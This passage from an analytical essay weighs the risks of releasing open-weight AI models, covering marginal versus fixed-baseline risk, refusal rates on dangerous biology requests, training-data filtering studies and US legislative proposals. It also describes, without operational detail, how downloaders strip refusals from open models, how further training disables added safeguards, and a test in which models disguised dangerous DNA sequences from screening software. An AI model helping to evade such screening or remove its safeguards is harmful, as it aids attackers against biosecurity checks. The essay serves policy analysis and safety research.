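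That support is limited, because real users would have more time and could combine the model with a search engine. Ten people per group is also too few to reveal a rare success. If one novice in 20 could write a good plan with Beam, there would be about a 60% chance that a group of ten included no such person. The person who scored 56 is the most interesting participant because the danger may come from a few unusually able or persistent people. Without an internet-only group, nobody can tell whether this person needed Kimi K3. Ten more participants with a search engine would not have settled the question, but they would have given a rough idea of what such people can do without a model.

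In chemistry, the company returned to something close to the textbook claim, writing that Beam's knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". On the multiple-choice chemistry test it reported, Beam scored 62.4%, and the full set of open models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. The scores support the view that Beam has no more knowledge of dangerous chemistry than its rivals, but they do not show how any of these models compares with a textbook.

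### How small steps add up

If ten models come out one after another and each raises the risk by 5% compared with the one before, the total risk goes up by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although each developer can truthfully report an increase of only 5%. The fifteenth such release would take the risk past double its original level.

Tests could easily miss each of these steps. A 5% improvement raises a test score from 40% to 42%, and Wallace and colleagues note that the uncertainty in some of their results is several percentage points wide. Ten developers could therefore each honestly report no significant difference from the previous model and together miss a large total increase.

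The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many minor increases in risk lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. OpenAI's researchers similarly recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach a high level of danger without any single large jump.

The calculation depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that every release is more dangerous than anything already available. If ten companies release equally capable models, the tenth may add almost no risk. Most of Beam's scores were below those of the best open models, so it probably added less risk over existing open models than gpt-oss did when it was released. But a model can increase risk without scoring higher, for example by being cheaper to run, easier to modify or less likely to invent facts.

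The second assumption is that defences stay the same. If defenders reduced the risk by 5% after each release, they would slightly more than cancel the increase, and after ten releases the risk would be about 2.5% lower than at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* also says that better defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve. But a developer that relies on this should show that defences have improved, because comparing each model with the previous one does not account for them.

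### When an equal model is already public

Developers reply that withholding one model changes little once people can download another that is just as good. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) largely accept this, writing that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and at Z.AI, which develops the GLM open models.

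This is a strong argument about a single release. If Kimi K3 is public and Beam is no more helpful to an attacker, keeping Beam private would deprive honest users of it and barely hinder attackers. NTIA's 2024 test rested partly on the same argument.

The marginal-risk argument works less well when several equally capable models are all still unreleased. Suppose two companies each have an unreleased model that is more capable than anything public. Each expects the other to release, so it counts its own added risk as zero and releases too. The risk has risen, but neither company's assessment includes the increase.

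Waiting can also be worthwhile when a rival is certain to release an equally capable model later. Suppose a release would lead to 0.2 extra attacks a year, and the rival's model will come out in six months. Waiting until then would prevent 0.1 attacks on average. A company may reasonably think that six months of benefits outweigh this harm, but it should not treat the harm as zero.

Some companies acknowledge that they depend on each other. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and a similar statement by Google DeepMind. They also point out that OpenAI's assessment depends on what other companies do because it uses marginal risk. They worry that if one company adopts weaker standards, the others will come under pressure to match it.

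### Fixed baselines and absolute thresholds

One remedy is to compare every new model with the same baseline, such as people using the web without any AI, so that small increases add up in the results. In the example of ten releases, the last developer would report a 63% increase instead of 5%. Google DeepMind already uses this kind of baseline for cyberattacks, according to Anterola and colleagues, who list it as "without generative AI".

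An absolute threshold sets a level of ability or expected harm at which a developer must act, whatever its rivals have released. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, compared with what they could do without it. Wallace and colleagues used this threshold alongside the comparison with other open models, and relied on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below it.

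Closed models soon passed that level. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that open models are six months to a year behind closed ones. If that applies to biology, open models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. This is a rough inference, not a test result, but it shows why rating a model only against other open models is not enough, since all of them could be above the threshold.

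Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every company. For each kind of attack, they multiply the expected number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm done by each success. They do this with and without AI, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences:

Extra harm = sum of (attempts × chance of success × harm, with AI) − (attempts × chance of success × harm, without AI)

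They then adjust the result for how widely the developer makes the model available. A public service has a factor of 1, and open weights can have a higher factor because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

Their figures for cybercrime show why a small percentage can be misleading. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 5% increase on the central figure, which is a risk ratio of 1.05, adds $25 billion a year, an amount few people would call negligible.

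The method works less well for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold, because there have been too few attacks to measure and nobody knows how test scores translate into successful attacks. Even for cybercrime, they describe many of their inputs as illustrative. An absolute threshold for biological weapons, the area where people worry most about a catastrophe, would therefore depend heavily on judgement.

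A fixed baseline also becomes harder to study over time. The internet-only group in the trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues already had to avoid AI summaries. As AI becomes part of ordinary search, fewer people will have experience of looking things up without it. Researchers can still create such a group in an experiment, but they will learn less and less from it about what people would do if a developer withheld its model.

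Tse and colleagues combine both approaches. They propose "red lines" that would suspend a release, and regular reviews of whether the cumulative increase in ability means the threshold should change. They say that nobody has yet worked out thresholds specifically for open weights, and argue that these should be stricter than those for closed models. But they recommend lighter checks for open models well below the best closed ones. As closed models improve, a model that once needed the most thorough testing could qualify for a lighter check without becoming any less dangerous, and the red lines would have to prevent this.

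A sensible assessment would report both comparisons. Comparing the model with existing open models shows whether withholding it would prevent much harm, and comparing it with a fixed baseline shows how much risk open models have added altogether. If the added risk is small in the first comparison and large in the second, withholding one model will achieve little. Governments and developers would then have to agree on a limit for future models or strengthen other defences.

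### A verdict from 2024 and the attacks of 2026

Even a careful comparison can go out of date, as one about software attacks did. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way, and both attackers and defenders had long had other automated tools. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because security professionals routinely look for flaws too, and a developer may not be able to tell them from criminals.

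They said this verdict assumed that defenders would keep better access to the most advanced tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved.

By September 2026 officials were questioning these assumptions. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Software companies were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

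Two months later, on 24 November, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, as Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* for the news site CyberScoop. The attackers were using automated tools meant for security testing, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The effects ranged from service outages to intruders gaining control of computer systems.

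The NCSC's account closely parallels the argument about textbooks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency said none of the weaknesses were new and the tools "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. But the agency also said the tools contributed to "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. The textbook argument, applied to these tools, would have been right that they offered nothing new but wrong that they saved no effort, and more attacks followed.

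The evidence does not show how much of the rise came from open models. Neither Johnson nor Martin gives the number of attacks or says how many used an open model instead of resold access to a closed one. If attackers could easily have switched to resold access, removing the open models might have prevented few attacks. The automated tools may have mattered more than the models. Johnson reported that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference attackers were getting good results even from older open models.

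Righetti warns that tools built after a model's release can make it more helpful. Developers would need to retest old open models with new tools as well as test each new model.

Kapoor and colleagues described the risk as it stood in 2024 and stated what would have to remain true for their verdict to hold. None of this shows that they were wrong then, but quoting the verdict in late 2026 without rechecking those conditions would be a mistake. The same applies to the early trials of biological planning.

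### How far this applies to laboratory work

Attacking software is unusually easy to speed up, because an attacker can do all the work on a computer, learn within seconds whether an attempt has succeeded, and try again with almost no effort. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 50 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. If AI cuts the effort per attempt to a tenth, the same attacker can make 500, and the chance rises to more than 99%, even though each attempt is no more likely to work.

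Someone working in a laboratory may need weeks and fresh materials for each attempt. If each attempt has the same 1% chance of success, three attempts give about a 3% chance of at least one success. Faster answers from a model do not make cells grow faster or provide more equipment, so the number of attempts may hardly change. To help, the model would have to make each attempt more likely to work, and doubling that chance would raise the total to only about 6%.

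Also, many more people want to break into computers than to cause mass death, and many of them can make money from it. The rise in software attacks is therefore poor evidence that biological or chemical attacks will increase at a similar rate. It is better evidence about the parts of weapons work that people do on a computer, such as finding and combining published information. The difference between the two fields is large for now, but it will shrink if commercial laboratories can take over more of the practical work.

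The software attacks count against one general form of the textbook argument, that a tool cannot increase harm if it offers nothing new. Whether such a tool increases harm depends on how much of the remaining work it can make easier, and laboratory work leaves the attacker far more to do than a software attack does.

The NCSC could notice a rise within three months because organisations report cyberattacks all the time, and news of attacks will soon contradict an outdated verdict about software. Attempts to make biological or chemical weapons are too rare for a rise to show up that quickly, so an outdated verdict about laboratory work could go unchallenged until an attack succeeds, unless researchers keep repeating their trials.

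## What open release changes, and what removing dangerous text from training shows

A closed model can teach a beginner as well as an open one can, so critics of publishing the weights have to show both that models help people and that openness itself makes that help more dangerous.

### A book and a file of weights

Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't recall the copies and doesn't find out who uses them or why. The same is true of a publisher that has sold copies of a book. Most societies accept this about chemistry textbooks, so it can't by itself justify restricting a model.

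| | Published book | Closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the publisher withdraw it? | Not the copies already sold | Yes | Not the copies already downloaded |
| Can the publisher see how people use it? | No | Yes | Not when people run it themselves |
| Does it answer the reader's questions? | No | Yes | Yes |

Open weights combine the permanence and privacy of a book with the teaching ability of a closed model. How much that matters depends on the effort claim. An open model is another textbook if answering questions adds nothing to printed text, but if it adds a lot, open release gives everyone that help permanently and privately, including the few people who want to cause mass harm.

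The developer of a closed model can still withdraw it after release. In June 2026, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Meta could not have disabled Llama 2 in this way once it had released the weights. Defenders of open weights can cite the same episode in favour of open release, because honest customers suddenly lost a tool they could have kept if they had held the weights.

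A developer's control over a closed model also helps only when the developer can tell when to use it, and most questions a beginner in a laboratory needs to ask sound innocent. Closed models therefore have the largest advantage when requests are openly dangerous or when suspicious patterns appear across many conversations.

### How often open models refuse

Open models differ greatly in how often they refuse plainly dangerous requests. Of the 398 high-risk biological requests in Reflection AI's test, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten open models refused more than 35.9%.

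The more cautious models lost little usefulness. Beam answered 97.2% of 144 harmless scientific questions, and the other models answered between 97.7% and 100%. This makes it hard for a developer to argue that honest biologists need a model that answers dangerous requests.

The rates measure only how often a model was willing to answer. A wrong or useless answer counted as compliance, so a model that refused 30% of the requests did not necessarily give dangerous help with the other 70%. The test also used single questions instead of long conversations. A majority vote of three open models determined whether each answer was a refusal, and all three were also among the models tested.

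Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its built-in refusals, and once one person shares an altered copy, others can use it without repeating that work. The developer of a closed model backs up its refusals with filters, monitoring and the power to close accounts, and each attacker has to get past all of them. An open model's developer can't apply these safeguards to downloaded copies.

Refusals in an open model may still stop people who act on impulse or who don't know that altered copies exist. They are least effective against determined attackers, the kind that defenders of the textbook claim usually have in mind.

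SecureBio, which created the 398 requests, writes in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that a handful of very capable closed models have the strongest safeguards, but that these offer little practical security if capable open models answer freely. This reverses the usual marginal-risk argument, in which developers cite a permissive rival to show that one more release changes little. SecureBio treats the same rival as a reason why everyone else's precautions fail. Both arguments rely on attackers being able to choose whichever model is easiest to misuse.

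### Training a model without the dangerous text

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge in the model. Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning it by removing documents that contain it from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training, from scratch, several models that differed only in their training text. The researchers came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research lab), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

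They first compiled a list of technical terms from papers on biology with possible military or terrorist uses. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict filter removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part. Many were harmless, so for a second version of the final part, they used a small language model to classify the flagged documents and kept those labeled safe. This version removed only 4.96% of the documents in that part.

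To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Someone can get 46% right without knowing the subject, just by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers used two harder versions. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

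| Training text | Harder multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then the lighter one | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering reduced their scores to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, filtering removed roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The researchers suspect that some of the remaining advantage came from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

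General ability hardly changed. The strict filter lowered the average score by about half a point. The average was higher with the lighter filter, but almost entirely because of one test, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. The researchers acknowledge that four standard tests can miss a loss in some narrower subject.

The effect also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text about the missing subject. The models still knew much less about it than the unfiltered one. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after the original training. Even further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon disabled one of those added safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

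The researchers don't think the protection is permanent. Someone able to run this much training could run more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain. Public text can be expensive to find and sort even when it is free to read, and they note that the collection of papers and questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to create.

The researchers then tested what happens when a user supplies the missing text. They had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then put each question in the prompt with its abstract. The filtered models now answered well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of dangerous subjects made it harder to get good answers this way, but no combination of defences withstood every attack they tried.

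### What this means for the textbook claim

The experiment supports LeCun's claim about content, at least for small models. Models trained without the documents learned far less of what was in them, so the unfiltered model had evidently learned this material from existing text rather than deriving it.

The experiment also seems to count against the effort claim, because a model that becomes less useful to an attacker without certain documents must have been contributing something when it had them. But O'Brien and colleagues measured how useful the answers were, not what people could do with them. If a user could find every missing answer with a minute's searching, the filtered model would score much lower even though the user would lose only a minute per question.

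In the trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with only the internet failed nearly all of the difficult virology questions. If their model could not supply the answers, such people would need far more than a minute to find them. Together, the two studies make it likely that filtering dangerous text from training data reduces uplift, but a direct test would have to give novices filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model.

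This also creates a problem for defenders who say that filtering would deprive honest biologists of a useful tool. It would do so only if the model were easier to use than textbooks, in which case filtering would also deprive an attacker with similar training.

The models recovered the answers when they had the abstracts, which favours the defenders because it suggests that public text still supplies much of the information. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues make a point close to LeCun's. They write that a model that depends on a search tool for dangerous information probably offers limited uplift, because people could use the tool themselves.

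Their test can't settle whether this is true. They asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract, so a person who had the right abstract hardly needed a model. The test left out finding the right paper among millions and combining several papers that each contain part of the answer, both of which a good tutor helps with. A filtered model can still help a user read a paper on a subject it wasn't trained on. It is less useful than a model that already knows which paper to get, but may still be better than no model.

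In the virology design task from the trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, models gave no clear advantage when everyone had the key paper. That result is consistent with the footnote, but one flawed task is weak evidence that a model adds little once the user has the right document.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters and were weaker than other open models of their size. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the general biology that the filter leaves in.

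Results from OpenAI's gpt-oss suggest that, in practice, a model can retain much hazardous knowledge after its training text is filtered. OpenAI said it had filtered the text, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). Yet gpt-oss-120b was one of the 13 open models that scored well above the expert reference on laboratory work with human pathogens, and in OpenAI's worst-case tests a modified gpt-oss slightly outscored rival open models in biology.

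OpenAI may have removed only a narrow set of documents, or the model may have reconstructed the missing information. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because OpenAI has not said exactly what it removed. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI and co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Goldman that the large AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about such matters.

A more informative example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training text. Moonshot also trained a version that kept this material and compared the two on a test of exploiting real software flaws.

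| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3. The released model was still much better at hacking than Kimi K3, its predecessor, and solved more than twice as many tasks. But Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and filtering made a difference by that standard, because it moved the model from just above DeepSeek's to just below it.

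O'Brien and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this modest effect. They think filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Facts about particular viruses fit that description, but hacking also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. On a test of coding agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model that understands software this well can probably find many flaws without having read about attacks.

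If this explanation is right, filtering will do more to keep specific biological facts out of a model than to reduce its ability to work out why an experiment failed. Textbooks are worst at providing that second kind of help.

### Three recommendations and their costs

People who hold different views of the textbook claim tend to recommend different policies.

| Recommendation | View behind it | Main cost |
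|---|---|---|
| Release models openly, and control materials and DNA orders | Physical obstacles matter more than information | Sellers and honest laboratories bear the checks, and attackers look for the laxest supplier |
| Filter the training text, then release | Models add something to textbooks, but openness is valuable | Honest biologists get a less knowledgeable model |
| Withhold the weights above a set level of danger | Models may add a lot, and nobody can reverse a release | The public loses the benefits of the strongest open models, and a few companies keep control of them |

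Controls on materials work against all attackers, whether they learned from a book, a closed model or an open one. In the invented example from the discussion of marginal risk, an open model raised the number of harmful attacks from 1 a year to 1.8. The table shows how different measures would change that figure if controls stop half of all attacks and filtering removes half of the added risk.

| Measure | Attacks a year |
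|---|---|
| Open release alone | 1.8 |
| Release with filtering | 1.4 |
| Withholding the model | 1.0 |
| Release with controls | 0.9 |
| Release with filtering and controls | 0.7 |
| Withholding with controls | 0.5 |

On these figures, good controls prevent more attacks than withholding the model does. But even with controls in place, releasing the unfiltered model leads to 0.4 more attacks a year than withholding it. Adding the filter halves that difference.

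DNA orders are an obvious place for controls because companies that make DNA can check them for dangerous sequences, but models may learn to defeat the checks. Reflection AI tested whether the 13 open models could disguise dangerous sequences from screening software. Kimi K3 did best, averaging 46.2% of the available marks, and Beam got 27.9% without refusing once. The test used only ten sequences and the screening tools available in the test environment, and nobody ordered any DNA, so it does not show that real suppliers would have accepted orders for the disguised sequences. The results still give suppliers a reason to improve their checks as models improve, and to verify customers' identities as well as their orders.

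In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A filtered model can still use information given to it in a prompt. This helps attackers, but it also limits the loss to honest biologists, who can give the model the papers they are working on. The main practical drawback is that a developer has to choose what to remove before training, so a danger that emerges later may require training the model again.

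Withholding is the only one of the three policies that keeps a dangerous ability out of public hands when filtering fails. But it also sacrifices the most public benefit, and it prevents little if an equally capable model is already public. The first two policies sacrifice much less and work well together, so they can be justified without settling how much models add to textbooks. Withholding a model is justified only if releasing it would substantially increase the danger, because the public would lose so much.

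### Proposals in Washington

Congress has been considering bills that would promote open models and others that could block some of them. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The same month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

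By early December there were three further proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

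A power to block releases matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the government can use it only before the weights are published. Delays in regulation matter more too. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but according to Hashim and colleagues, most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then, open models will have passed today's best public closed models if they stay no more than a year behind closed ones.

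American law also has limited reach over open models because several of the strongest, including those from Moonshot and DeepSeek, come from China. A licensing rule that bound only American developers would leave these models online, and attackers could use them instead. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right points, because developers lose control once they publish the weights.
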